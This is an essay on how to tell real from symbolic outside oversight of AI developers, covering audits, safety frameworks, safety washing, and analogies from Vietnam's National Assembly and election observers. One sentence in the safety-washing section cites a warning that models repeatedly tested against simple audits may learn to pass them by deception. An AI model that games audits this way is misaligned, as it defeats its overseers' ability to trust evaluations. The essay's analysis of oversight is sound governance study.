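# Real and symbolic outside oversight of AI developers

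## What separates real oversight from symbolic oversight

The companies that build the most capable AI systems largely decide for themselves when a new model is safe enough to release. External oversight means that people the developer does not employ scrutinise it, through audits, public consultations or published commitments that outsiders can check. Supporters hope that outsiders will catch dangers the company missed or had reasons not to look for. Sceptics suspect that a company can host auditors, collect public comments and publish a policy without changing its plans.

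Outside oversight is real if some possible finding would change a decision that the developer would otherwise have made. If no finding would, the oversight is symbolic, even if formal procedures exist. Those who call a developer's oversight real and those who call it symbolic can cite the same documents, so the existence of a procedure is weak evidence for either view.

### Audits, consultations and safety frameworks

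An audit is an outside assessment of a developer's claims or practices that uses non-public information, such as internal test results or interviews with staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also require rigorous verification based on deep access. They grade audits on four levels of assurance and judge that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. If the assessor (the person or organisation carrying out the audit) finds a fault, the developer's leaders are meant to learn of it before release and then delay the model, repair it or restrict who can use it. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, a study of audits of DNA-matching software, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treat the analysis as only part of an audit, which also requires that the audited organisation face consequences or have to act on the result.

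In a public consultation, a developer asks people outside the company what it should do, for instance which requests a model should refuse. The answers should reach the people drafting the rule while they can still change it, or the consultation may have no effect on it. Westphal, Zhu and Kunapuli (2021), in *Leader Communication About Crowdsourcing and Participative Management*, discuss their research article "Seeking input when the train has left the station", which is about companies that separate participation from the actual decision. Answers can also go out of date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, object to one-time consultations on what audits should cover because AI systems and their effects on society keep changing.

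A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. Its thresholds are the levels of capability or risk that call for a stated response. Developers set them in advance to decide on that response before a finished model and a launch date add pressure. Because the developer both writes and applies the framework, it helps external oversight only to the extent that outsiders can check the developer's later conduct against it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) points out that the early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if safety measures were inadequate for a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria and found that they worked better as guides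 for a company's own experiments in managing risk than as tools for holding it to account. The scores were based on published documents, which cannot show whether a company keeps its commitments.

Much of the other public evidence also comes from the developers. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A risk report is the developer's own written argument about how much risk its models pose. System cards do mention outside testers, but Brundage and colleagues found the reporting patchy. Some cards mention them only in general terms, and some developers do not name them at all.

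### The counterfactual test

Take a developer about to release a model and an assessor about to report on it. Compare the chance that the release goes ahead as planned after a clean report with the chance that it goes ahead as planned after an adverse one:

$$R = P(\text{release} \mid \text{clean}) - P(\text{release} \mid \text{adverse})$$

*R* measures the developer's responsiveness. If the two chances are equal, *R* is zero and the oversight has no effect, however thorough the assessor was. A developer that ships on the promised day but adds a safeguard because of the report has changed its decision, so it has not shipped "as planned".

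Suppose an outside assessor reviews ten planned releases at each of two developers and reports serious problems in four at each. Developer A releases all ten models as planned, so its release rate is 100% after both clean and adverse reports, and *R* = 1 − 1 = 0. Developer B releases all six models with clean reports as planned but only one of the four with adverse reports, so *R* = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Both developers could truthfully announce that an outside assessor had reviewed every model.

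Developer B's record is good evidence of real oversight, though less conclusive than it looks. If its three halts had fallen at random among its ten releases, the chance that all three would land on the four releases with adverse reports is about 3%. With a single halt the chance would be 40%, so one delayed release after an adverse report shows very little by the count alone. A more serious concern than luck is that B's own safety team may have seen the same faults and would have stopped the three models without an outside assessor. Ruling this out would require comparing the same release under a clean report and under an adverse one, and nobody can observe both. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a launch plan dated before the report and changed after it, or a case in which the assessor objected and the developer's own staff did not.

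If an assessor never reports anything adverse, there is no data for estimating the second probability. Manheim and colleagues argue that an audit nobody can fail does not serve its full purpose. They also want auditors to report serious faults that the developer repairs before release, because a silent repair keeps the public and other developers from learning about the fault. By the counterfactual test, a silent repair still counts as real oversight because the assessor changed what the company released, although other outsiders cannot see that change.

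### Decoupling

In the classic sociological explanation, a company can keep up a procedure that changes nothing without acting in bad faith. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their offices, programmes and procedures because society expects them. These bring legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival, whether or not they help with the work, and often they hinder it. An organisation that enforced every expected procedure would create a record of its own inconsistencies, and one that dropped them would lose legitimacy, so organisations keep the procedures formally but let daily work depart from them. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. The term now covers a gap between stated policy and practice, or between practice and the policy's purpose.

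Inspection especially threatens such an organisation because an inspector may find something that damages its standing. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected inspection to decrease and become ceremonial. They also expected vague goals to replace measurable ones. Hospitals, for example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. Staff and outsiders assume each other is acting in good faith, and Meyer and Rowan insisted that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent", since committed employees often work hard behind the scenes to get good results. The extreme case is the facade institution, a formal body that its owner keeps for the impression it gives while making decisions without it.

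The theory applies best to outputs that are hard to evaluate, such as the safety of an AI model. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, concedes that auditors could at best prove that a model has dangerous capabilities, not that it lacks them.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) describes two kinds of decoupling. In one, policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. Westphal and Zajac found in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* that some large American corporations did this in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Under outside pressure to show control over their managers, they formally adopted share buyback programmes that stayed largely symbolic. An AI developer would do the same if, for example, it promised in its safety framework to test every model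 for help with biological weapons before release, then fell behind schedule and released a model before staff were available to run the tests.

In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, perhaps with great effort, but the activity has little to do with the goal. Suppose a developer runs all its biological tests on time and publishes every score, but the tests are multiple-choice quizzes on textbook facts. The developer has followed the rules without testing for the real danger, which is that a model could coach a novice through weeks of laboratory work. Bromley and Powell thought this was the more common and more consequential kind of decoupling, and expected it to leave organisations with ever more complex internal structures, permanent reform, and resources diverted from their core goals. Audits are prone to it. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell,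 2012) cites the accounting scholar Michael Power's observation that organisations set up committees and officers to manage the external audit, and that these can keep it away from the core of the work.

American forensic laboratories must validate the software that estimates whether a suspect's DNA is present in a sample, and a standard called ASB 018 sets requirements for that validation. Jin and colleagues examined five published validation reports and could read all five as compliant. The standard's drafters had wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use based on failures they saw in testing, but the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. Vague verbs in the standard, such as "address" and "consider", also allowed them to comply with little or no testing.

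These reports affect which evidence courts admit. In two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, judges excluded the software's results because the samples lay outside the range the laboratory's own validation had established. Judges will act on a limit when an audit has set one. If an audit sets no limits, they have no such basis for excluding results, but compliance with the standard can still count in favour of admitting the evidence, as it did in *U.S. v. Anderson*.

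The counterfactual test can also miss means–ends decoupling. The hypothetical developer with the quizzes might hold back every model that did badly on one, which would make it highly responsive, but to the wrong thing.

### Weak, advisory and untriggered oversight

Responsiveness has to be combined with a second number, the chance that the assessor notices a serious problem when there is one. Multiplying the two gives roughly how much the oversight lowers the chance that a dangerous model is released as planned. The result is approximate because it assumes that a developer with no assessor behaves like one with a clean report. If an honest but weak assessor catches one dangerous model in five, and the developer has a responsiveness of 0.75, the oversight lowers that chance by 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. An excellent assessor who catches nine in ten lowers it by 0.9 × 0 = 0 at a developer that ignores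 every report.

Weak oversight and symbolic oversight need different remedies. More money, time and access would help a weak assessor, but not one who is ignored. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) lists some ordinary causes of weakness, including too little computing power and expertise, missing evaluations, and testing that stops at release. It also lists selective disclosure by companies, which is harder to classify because a developer that chooses what the assessor sees can deliberately keep the chance of detection low.

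Advisory oversight informs a decision without binding anyone. Apollo Research noted in 2023 that auditors could only make recommendations, and that developers decided whether to act on them. It wanted regulators to back the auditors, and saw little point in audits that lead to no intervention. But advice can lead to intervention. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States, working in a field where participation is voluntary, found safety issues that developers then addressed before release. If the developers would have missed those issues on their own, the testing was real oversight, even without the power to block a release. However, *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) warns that developers may ignore recommendations that threaten their business interests. A company could follow nine recommendations that barely affect its business and ignore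 a tenth that threatens it, and its average responsiveness would still look excellent.

Real oversight is hardest to recognise when it never had to act because the developer complied in advance. A company that expects a strict assessor may fix its problems beforehand. Apollo Research and Brundage and colleagues both list this as a benefit of auditing, though they present it as plausible and have not measured it. The record would then show only clean reports and releases, as it would if the assessor approved everything automatically. One clue is whether the company has its own reports of safety failures that it caught before the auditor arrived. Manheim and colleagues say a responsible company will have such reports, and they would treat their absence as a red flag. A company could write up trivial faults for show, but an assessor with access to the internal records can judge whether the faults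 were trivial.

### Safety washing

Greenwashing means misleading people into thinking that a company's products or conduct are good for the environment. Safety washing is the AI counterpart. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, applied the term to companies that exaggerate their commitment to safety and so create a false sense of security. Scholl used it earlier, in *Safetywashing* (2022). The more recent paper *Safety Washing* uses the term in a narrower, technical sense, for existing tests systematically overstating how safe a language model is, which can happen without anyone meaning to mislead. Jin and colleagues use "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system.

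A weak audit may be worse than none. Apollo Research, which set out to be an auditor itself, accepted that audits might do net harm. Developers could use them to make poor safety practices look adequate, neglect their own safety work because they expect someone else to catch the problems, or cite them as a legal defense after an accident. Manheim and colleagues add that a company that repeatedly tests its models against simple audits may end up training them to pass by deception.

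Whether a weak audit does more harm than good depends on how much it makes everyone else relax. Suppose that a regulator working alone would stop 30% of dangerous releases and that a weak audit would independently stop 15%. If the regulator stays as alert as before, the two together stop about 40% (1 − 0.7 × 0.85). If clean audits make the regulator complacent and it stops only 10%, the total falls to 23.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.85), and the public would be safer without the audit. The audit helps only if the regulator still stops more than about 18%. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why the disagreement is largely about complacency. Both sides argue more from plausible mechanisms than from measurements of it.

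Apollo Research answered its own concern by arguing that an audit that finds only some of the flaws still lowers risk, and that careful communication, better methods and the licensing of auditors can limit false confidence. Brundage and colleagues regard today's limited assessments as a foundation to build on, provided that public authorities keep auditing from turning into "compliance theater". Aviation's history partly supports this view. The United States made some certification mandatory in 1926 and raised its standards significantly after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956.

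But that happened only after people died, and the reply only works for procedures that somebody is strengthening. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap*, financial audits have sometimes become rituals instead, because of the audited company's internal controls. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found cases in which AI developers revised their frameworks and made their commitments vaguer or weaker without explaining why.

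## Parliaments and consultations in regimes that can ignore them

An AI developer that brings in an assessor usually keeps the final decision for itself, as does a ruler who convenes a parliament he can overrule. Political scientists have long asked why such rulers convene parliaments and whether those parliaments change anything. Their evidence includes parliamentary transcripts and randomised experiments. None of the work described here is about companies, so it is mainly useful for suggesting questions to ask about the oversight of AI developers.

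A hybrid regime is a state that combines democratic institutions, such as elections and a parliament, with authoritarian rule. One type is competitive authoritarianism, which Lucan Way and Levitsky describe in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* as the coexistence of meaningful democratic institutions with serious abuse by those in power, so elections are competitive but unfair. Vietnam, which supplies much of the evidence below, is more closed than these regimes because it is a single-party state where even advocating multiparty democracy is taboo.

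*Executive compliance with parliamentary powers under authoritarianism* (Shalaby and Williamson, 2023) reports that nearly all modern autocracies have legislatures, which scholars once dismissed as window-dressing. Military regimes are the least likely to have one, but even they convened assemblies in 48% of country-years after the Cold War, according to a count cited in *Nodding or Needling* (Malesky and Schuler, 2010).

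### Why a ruler keeps a parliament

The simplest explanation is that rulers keep these parliaments for display, because foreign donors, investors and citizens judge a state partly by its formal institutions. This is close to Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations that adopt procedures for legitimacy. A parliament kept only for this purpose is a facade institution. If display were the only purpose, delegates would be busiest when outsiders were watching, they would say nothing that harmed the leadership, and no important bill would ever fail. Some of the evidence from Vietnam fits this explanation. The prime minister, the president and the party's general secretary all ran for seats in the National Assembly in 2007 and won more than 89% of the vote in their districts. They took no substantive part in the assembly's work, and Malesky and Schuler concluded that they seemed to run purely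 for democratic legitimacy. The political scientist Jennifer Gandhi has objected that dictators would not lavish resources on mere window-dressing. This argument seems weak, since a convincing display might be worth a great deal of money.

A second explanation is co-optation, in which the ruler uses parliament to win over opponents. A ruler who depends on repression has to give the army or the police a large share of the state's resources, and they may turn on him. It can be safer to give potential opponents seats and a limited say over policy. Gandhi and Przeworski, in a 2007 article that Malesky and Schuler quote, described parliaments as places where "demands can be revealed without appearing as acts of resistance". Other scholars think rulers mostly offer money and favours. If either version is right, seats should go to people who could otherwise cause trouble, and those people should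 press their groups' demands. They should also win some concessions, because a parliament that never conceded anything would not win anyone over. The ruler should want the bargaining done in private, because one group's success might encourage others.

Carles Boix and Milan Svolik focus on the allies a dictator governs with, such as generals and party bosses, whom he may be tempted to cheat. If they cannot see what he is doing, they may discover a betrayal too late, or suspect one that never happened and rebel anyway. Regular meetings under fixed rules let them check whether he is keeping the bargain, which also protects him by making a mistaken rebellion less likely. The arrangement should hold only while the allies could remove him. If he becomes strong enough to survive their anger, the meetings may continue but would probably no longer restrain him.

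The last explanation is that parliaments gather information. Subordinates tend to tell a dictator what he wants to hear, while a delegate from a distant province may report that farmers are angry before they start to protest. In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) connect this to an older distinction in the study of government between police patrols, in which the state inspects officials, and fire alarms, in which citizens and journalists report wrongdoing. Fire alarms can be cheaper than inspecting every official. Malesky and his coauthors see this logic in China's rules on open government information, which the state itself introduced and which apply to subordinate officials. A ruler who wants information should tolerate sharp criticism of ministers and local officials and act on some of it, but he has no need to tolerate criticism of himself.

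A ruler can have several of these motives at once, but the difference between information and the others matters for the counterfactual test. If a delegate's report leads the ruler to change a policy, the parliament has changed a decision and counts as real oversight, even though he has only corrected what he himself considers a mistake. Monitoring by allies can make him do something he would rather not do.

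### Pepinsky's objection

All of this assumes that the parliament itself has some effect. In *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism*, Pepinsky (2014) reviewed three prominent books on authoritarian institutions and gave reasons to doubt this. The institutions may be "epiphenomenal", meaning they are by-products of deeper political, social or economic relations and have no effect of their own.

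He drew on two bodies of theory. Rationalist theories of institutional design hold that people choose institutions for the results they expect. A ruler would not create a parliament he expected to constrain him, or would rewrite its rules as soon as it did. The parliaments we observe are therefore the ones whose results already suited the ruler or whoever was strong enough to bargain with him. Social conflict theory starts from struggles between groups over wealth and power. If business owners are strong enough to make a ruler respect their property, he will do so with or without a parliament, which only reflects their strength.

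An invented example shows how a researcher could credit parliaments with an effect they don't have. Of 100 regimes, half have a strong business class and half a weak one. In the first group 80% respect property, and in the second 20% do, whether or not they have a parliament. Rulers who face a strong business class are more likely to set up a parliament, so 40 of the first 50 regimes have one, against 10 of the other 50. Of the 50 regimes with a parliament, 34 (32 + 2) respect property, or 68%. Of the 50 without one, 16 (8 + 8) do, or 32%. A researcher who compared only these two percentages could conclude that parliaments roughly double the protection of property, when the difference comes entirely from the strength of the business class.

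The objection also applies to how long a parliament survives. One that has lasted thirty years may have lasted because it never got in anyone's way. Much of the evidence Pepinsky's opponents relied on is open to this objection. Regimes with legislatures do last longer and grow faster on average, but Malesky and Schuler point out that the cross-country studies mostly recorded only whether a country had a legislature, not how it worked. Data on AI companies would have the same weakness. Cautious executives might both invite more auditors and delay more models, and researchers would credit the auditors with the delays.

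Anne Meng replies in *Constraining Dictatorship* that institutions bind a ruler when they give other people real power. Suppose a weak new ruler has to give a rival control of the defence ministry. Pepinsky's argument explains why the ruler accepted this, since the arrangement reflected the balance of power at the time. But it also changed that balance by giving the rival soldiers. If the ruler tries to break the agreement five years later, he will face a stronger opponent than the one he bargained with.

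On Meng's view too, a parliament that gives nobody any power should not restrain the ruler, and a secure ruler has little reason to create one that gives anyone power. Her argument adds a way to test an institution, by checking whether people outside the ruler's circle can now do anything they could not do before it existed. If they can't, its age and good reputation are not evidence of restraint.

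### Who asks questions in Vietnam's assembly

Comparing delegates within a single parliament, rather than comparing whole countries, holds the regime constant. Twice a year, delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly question ministers on live television. Malesky and Schuler collected more than 800 pages of transcripts from four of these query sessions in the assembly elected in 2007, and coded each question by whether it criticised a minister, a ministry or the government. They also asked four journalists who covered the assembly to rate the questions independently.

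Of the 493 delegates, 162 asked a total of 776 questions, 31% of them critical. The other two-thirds, whom Vietnamese speakers call "nodding" delegates, said nothing in any of the four sessions.

Who nominated a delegate made a considerable difference. Party and state bodies in Hanoi had put forward 165 of the 876 candidates, and election commissions in the provinces had put forward the rest. Some delegates in each group worked for the assembly full-time. For the provincial nominees this meant running a local office and receiving petitions from voters, while the central nominees mostly worked on committees in Hanoi. Malesky and Schuler estimated how each type would behave, holding constant things like age, career and the province's wealth:

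| Type of delegate | Questions over four sessions | Share of questions that were critical |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial nominee, full-time | 2.5 | 26% |
| Provincial nominee, part-time | 0.8 | 10% |
| Central nominee, full-time | 0.9 | 9% |
| Central nominee, part-time | 0.9 | 10% |

Full-time delegates were more critical than part-time delegates only among those whom Hanoi had not nominated. The full-time delegates whom Hanoi had nominated, who had the most to lose by challenging the leadership, were the least critical group. Delegates whose provinces depended on central government money were also less critical.

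When Malesky and Schuler dropped the silent delegates from the analysis, the differences in criticism among the remaining delegates were no longer statistically significant. The evidence is therefore better on who speaks than on how critical they are. Outspoken people may also have been more likely to take full-time posts in the provinces, since delegates were not assigned to these roles at random. The provincial nominees were hardly outsiders, since 91% of all delegates belonged to the Communist Party and its provincial committees controlled the local election boards.

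The leadership could also win votes by calling on delegates who had stayed silent. It did this when large numbers of delegates objected that its plan to merge Ha Tay province into Hanoi was inefficient. Malesky and Schuler see this as part of how the system works, since critics get a hearing but delegates who depend on the regime always outnumber them. They add that the party could raise or lower the number of critics at any time by changing the number of full-time seats or the nomination rules.

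Malesky and Schuler offer some evidence that the questions changed decisions, though they call it anecdotal. Some analysts linked the dismissals of two ministers to their poor performances in query sessions. After delegates asked sharp questions about cheating in university entrance exams, officials merged those exams with the ones at the end of high school. In June 2009 delegates pressed the deputy prime minister on why the government had let a Chinese company mine bauxite without open discussion. The party then promised the assembly regular written reports on the project, a much smaller concession than changing the project itself.

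In the clearest case, a year later, the assembly rejected the prime minister's plan for a $56 billion high-speed railway, with 42% against, 38% in favour and 20% abstaining. According to Malesky, Schuler and Tran, no proposal from a prime minister or president had failed there before. By the counterfactual test, this looks like real oversight. Pepinsky's objection still leaves room for doubt, because we cannot tell from the vote whether the party's leaders were united behind the railway. If they were divided, or were content to see it fail, the assembly may have formalised a decision already made elsewhere against the prime minister.

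### What publicity did to the delegates

People who want better oversight often ask for more of it to be public. Malesky and colleagues tested the effect of publicity in the same assembly in 2010, working with VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper. They gave 144 randomly chosen delegates a page each on the newspaper's website, while the other 318 delegates in the study had none. During the session, VietnamNet posted everything the 144 said and updated a scorecard every day. The scorecard showed the number of speeches each delegate made, the number of questions they asked and how many of those were critical, along with the highest, lowest and average scores for comparison. The column had drawn 1.3 million page views before the session opened.

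In a democracy, publicity should improve politicians' work because voters can remove the bad ones. In Vietnam, it could instead make delegates more cautious, because the leadership has more influence over their careers than voters do and may tolerate criticism in the chamber that it would not want the whole country to read. The economist Andrea Prat has also shown that experts may play safe and conform when onlookers can see what they do but understand its consequences less well than they do.

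On average, the pages had no detectable effect. The change in the number of questions asked since the previous session was 0.02 higher for delegates with pages than for those without, and the uncertainty around that figure was many times larger. The paper's well-known result is that the effect varied with the number of internet subscriptions, which Malesky and colleagues checked because hardly anyone could read the pages in provinces where few people had internet access. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, with about 8 subscriptions per 100 residents, delegates with pages asked about one question fewer than the others and cut the critical share of their questions by about 12 percentage points more.

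That result is uncertain because Malesky and colleagues randomised the web pages but could not randomise internet access, and well-connected provinces differ in other ways. For example, their leaders are more likely to be hoping for promotion to Hanoi and may have told their delegates to keep quiet. The researchers raised this possibility but had no data to test it. The two cities are also at the far end of the range of internet access. At the average level, about 1.3 subscriptions per 100 residents, the estimates imply almost no effect. When the researchers compared the session with each delegate's average over the previous five sessions, the effect of each extra subscription shrank to about a third of its size for the number of questions and two-fifths for criticism. James Anderson of the World Bank gave his comment on the experiment a title with the opposite conclusion, *Sunshine works*.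 Television already covered the query sessions, so the experiment tested the effect of tracking individuals in a parliament that was already partly open.

Another finding fits both co-optation and display. In provinces with good internet access, delegates with pages gave more speeches in the assembly's debates on draft laws. These debates work rather like a consultation, because delegates comment on the text instead of confronting a minister, and staff compile the comments for the committee that drafts the final version. The delegates seem to have replaced risky criticism with safe and visible effort. An outsider who counted speeches would have thought that publicity had made them better representatives.

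The next election, in 2011, suggests why. Delegates with pages were about 10% less likely than the others to keep their seats, mostly because the authorities did not nominate them again. (The estimate for renomination alone is significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds.) Malesky and colleagues found essentially no reaction from voters in turnout, spoiled ballots or opinion surveys. Among delegates with pages, each question asked was associated with a higher chance of having to run in a difficult district and a chance of promotion nearly 5 percentage points lower, against a baseline of 22%. Delegates without pages who asked questions were slightly more likely to get an easy district. It seems that the party rewarded delegates for questions nobody was tracking but punished them for the same questions when a page recorded them. The researchers called the evidence about questions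 tentative, since the pages had already influenced who was willing to speak.

A later trial in the same assembly had a more hopeful result. In *Testing Legislator Responsiveness to Citizens and Firms in Single-Party Regimes* (2019), Malesky, Todd and colleagues privately told some delegates what citizens in their province thought, told others what local companies thought, and told a third group nothing. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, delegates who received the citizens' views prepared more for debate and were more likely to speak. The evidence on what they said was mixed. The assembly does not publish individual delegates' votes, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone voted differently. Why the delegates responded is also in dispute. In *Can Elections Motivate Responsiveness in a Single-Party Regime?*, Malesky,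 Todd and Tran designed another experiment to separate the effect of electoral pressure from that of instructions from party leaders.

Together, the two trials suggest that delegates will use outside information when it helps them do a job the leadership approves of, but become cautious when outsiders watch them individually and the leadership controls their future.

### Promises on paper

A constitution takes less effort to put on display than a parliament, because it doesn't need members. *Sham Constitutions* (2013), by David Law and Mila Versteeg, compares the rights that countries' constitutions promise with the rights their governments respect in practice. Law and Versteeg call a constitution a sham when the government fails to deliver what the text promises. The same comparison can be made for any written commitment that outsiders can check, including an AI company's safety framework.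 It can expose policy–practice decoupling, but it cannot show that a kept promise had any effect, since a government may respect a right it never intended to violate.

A promise made for show can still cause trouble for whoever made it. *The Power of Empty Promises* (Distelhorst 2017) studies Chinese activists who used official procedures that the state had little intention of honouring. The state may refuse an activist's formal request for information, but the refusal breaks its own rules, and a newspaper can report the breach. This gives activists an argument they would not have had if the state had promised nothing.

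This complicates the idea of a facade institution. The institution was symbolic in the official's decision about the request, which it did not change, but it may have changed a later decision by making the first one embarrassing. This effect depends on a press that can report the breach and someone higher up who dislikes the embarrassment. Vietnamese journalists receive weekly instructions on which stories they may not cover, and those stories sometimes include the most sensitive query sessions.

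### What to ask about a company

The evidence from Vietnam is a reason to look first at who appoints the overseers. Delegates nominated by the central government rarely challenged it, whatever the assembly's formal powers. For an AI developer, the equivalent question is who chooses the assessor, or who decides which members of the public to consult. An assessor picked by the developer may still be honest, as some of the central government's nominees were. But a developer that can choose among several assessors can pick a lenient one without anyone behaving improperly.

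The power to dismiss may matter even more. Vietnam's leaders did not need to silence delegates during a session, because they could decline to nominate them again. A developer that can end an assessor's contract, or decline to renew it, has much the same power. Outsiders would find it hard to tell when a developer had used this power, because a lapsed contract looks like an ordinary business decision. It would help to know whether any assessor has published a damaging report and then worked for the same developer again.

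Lively argument over permitted subjects can make an institution look freer than it is, so it also helps to know which subjects are closed. Delegates could ask the minister of agriculture about rice prices but not whether Vietnam should have a second party. Similarly, a company might let assessors examine a model's test results in great detail but give them no say over the launch date or the decision to build the next model. Even if the assessors asked searching questions and all their findings led to repairs, the most important decisions would have had no outside scrutiny.

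Meng's question of who gains power is probably the most useful of the questions, because an outsider can often answer it from a contract or a published policy without waiting for a crisis. Assessors gain a new power if the arrangement lets them publish without permission, take a concern directly to the board, or delay a release. If they can only write to the executives who commissioned the work, they have gained nothing that those executives cannot take back.

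The publicity experiment raises a difficulty that none of these questions removes. Confidential assessors may be franker, but outsiders then have to take the company's word for what the assessors said. If the company publishes everything, assessors may write cautious reports and favour safe, visible work. Malesky and colleagues note that in most countries with freedom of information laws, citizens cannot obtain the working papers behind a decision until officials have carried it out. A company could make a similar compromise by publishing its assessors' advice in full some months after each release. This would protect candour only if the company could not dismiss or otherwise punish the assessors once the advice came out.

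### Where the comparison fails

A company has much less power than a dictatorship. Courts can hold it to its contracts, including its contract with an assessor, and its executives cannot dismiss the judge. Customers can move to a rival, and investors can withhold money or replace the management. Employees can resign and take their skills to a competitor. Citizens of an authoritarian state often cannot leave, and those who stay may be imprisoned for objecting.

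These pressures can give a purely advisory assessor some influence. In Boix and Svolik's account, monitoring by a ruler's allies restrains him only if they are able to overthrow him, whereas a senior researcher at an AI company needs only another job offer to threaten to leave. If an adverse report would lead several such people to resign, executives may act on it even though no rule requires them to. An institution that would be a facade in Hanoi could therefore have real effects at a company, and its formal rules alone would not show this.

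But the pressures do not all favour caution. A company can lose business to rivals by delaying a release as well as by shipping a bad product, and investors may care more about the launch date than about the assessor's concerns. Courts enforce legal duties and contracts, which may not include anything in a voluntary safety framework. The people a dangerous model would harm most may not be customers, investors or staff, so they could not protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere.

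Co-optation also applies poorly to AI companies. A dictator co-opts opponents because they might overthrow him, but few of an AI company's critics could do anything comparable, so the company may have less reason to make real concessions to them. It may still have just as much reason to put on a display for regulators, who could impose rules it does not want.

There is also less evidence about companies. Scholars of authoritarian rule can compare dozens of regimes over many decades, and they still disagree about whether parliaments restrain anyone. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and their arrangements with outside assessors are a few years old. Malesky and Schuler could read 800 pages of questions to ministers, but the equivalent exchanges between assessors and AI developers are mostly confidential.

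## Election observers and how governments adapt to them

An election observation mission is closer to an invited audit than a parliament is. Its members come from abroad, observe for a few weeks and publish a verdict. The government they will be judging must first invite and accredit them, and it can then restrict where they go. The ACE Project's *Election Observation* sets out the access observers should have, including free movement, contact with all sides and no non-disclosure agreements about election technology. Even a mission that gets all this sees only a small part of the process. International IDEA's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* found that organisations had an average of 80 observers on election day and spent 24 days in the country.

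Studies of these missions suggest three effects to look for in any audit. The audited party may cheat less where the assessor looks, move its cheating elsewhere, and seek out an assessor who will approve. The comparison with AI developers is loose, because a government that stuffs ballot boxes is cheating on purpose, while a developer's safety work may fall short because the developer is in a hurry.

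### Why a government that cheats invites observers

In 1958 the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked the Organization of American States and the United Nations to observe his country's election, and both declined. By 2006 foreign observers attended more than 80% of the world's elections, including many that the host governments were rigging. In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, Hyde (2011) tried to explain why leaders would let in observers who might expose them.

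Hyde's explanation draws on the economics of used cars. Buyers cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, so the owner of a sound car needs a signal, such as a warranty, that would cost the owner of a bad car more. Powerful states rewarded governments that seemed to be democratizing, especially from the 1980s on. Leaders who meant to hold honest elections invited observers to prove it, at little risk to themselves. Once foreign governments believed that every honest government did this, dishonest ones had to invite observers too. Established democracies were mostly exempt because nobody doubted them. One-party states had little to gain from observers, and Hyde lists Vietnam among the countries that refused them at every election after 2000.

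For the countries in between, refusing observers came to look like a sign of guilt. Barack Obama mentioned the absence of observers when he expressed doubts about Iran's 2009 election, and The Economist's *What do Election Observers Do?* (2017) described refusal as almost an admission of fraud. A leader who plans to cheat therefore has to weigh the near-certain harm of refusing observers against the risk of a damning report. In simplified terms, he should invite them if the chance of such a report, multiplied by the harm it would do him, is smaller than the harm from refusing. In the early 1990s observers often endorsed bad elections, which made inviting them attractive. They later became better at catching fraud, but by then refusing them was damaging too, so leaders kept inviting them and looked for ways to make a damning report less likely.

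When most governments invite observers, an invitation is weak evidence of honesty. Suppose half of all governments are honest, and that 98% of the honest ones and 80% of the dishonest ones invite observers. A refusal leaves only a 9% chance that the government is honest, but an invitation raises the chance from 50% to just 55%. Almost all the information comes from the observers' reports. The same would be true of AI companies if nearly every careful developer admitted auditors. While thorough audits remain rare, refusing one is much weaker evidence of carelessness, because many careful developers would not have had one either.

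### What observers changed in Armenia

Comparing observed elections with unobserved ones cannot show whether observers reduce fraud, because governments may invite observers to elections that would have been free of fraud anyway. *The Observer Effect in International Politics* (Hyde 2007) avoids this problem by comparing observed and unobserved polling stations within one very fraudulent election, Armenia's 2003 presidential contest. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent 233 observers to the first round on 19 February and 193 to the runoff on 5 March. OSCE staff gave each team a confidential list of polling stations. The staff had no local data on how people were likely to vote, and they picked the stations arbitrarily so that the teams would cover the whole country without overlapping.

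This came close to assigning observers at random. The incumbent, Robert Kocharian, was the candidate best placed to organise widespread fraud, so if observers reduced it, he should have done worse where they went. Hyde's book gives the following figures for his average share of the vote:

| Comparison | Stations not visited | Stations visited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round vote, by first-round visit | 54.2% | 48.3% | −5.9 points |
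| Runoff vote, by runoff visit | 69.3% | 67.3% | −2.0 points |
| Runoff vote, by first-round visit | 70.2% | 66.2% | −4.0 points |

The last row suggests that officials who were visited in the first round cheated less in the runoff, perhaps because they expected another visit. It also means that the 2-point gap overstates the effect of the runoff visits alone, because observers had already been to 58% of the stations they visited in the runoff but only 34% of the rest. If the effects of the two visits simply add up, about half of the gap came from the first-round visits.

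Observers visited 42% of polling stations in the first round. Hyde found that Kocharian's vote share was 5.8 points lower at those stations than at the others, and calculates that the visits lowered his national share by about 2.4 points. His official share was 49.48%, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a runoff, so the observers may have forced one, which he won comfortably.

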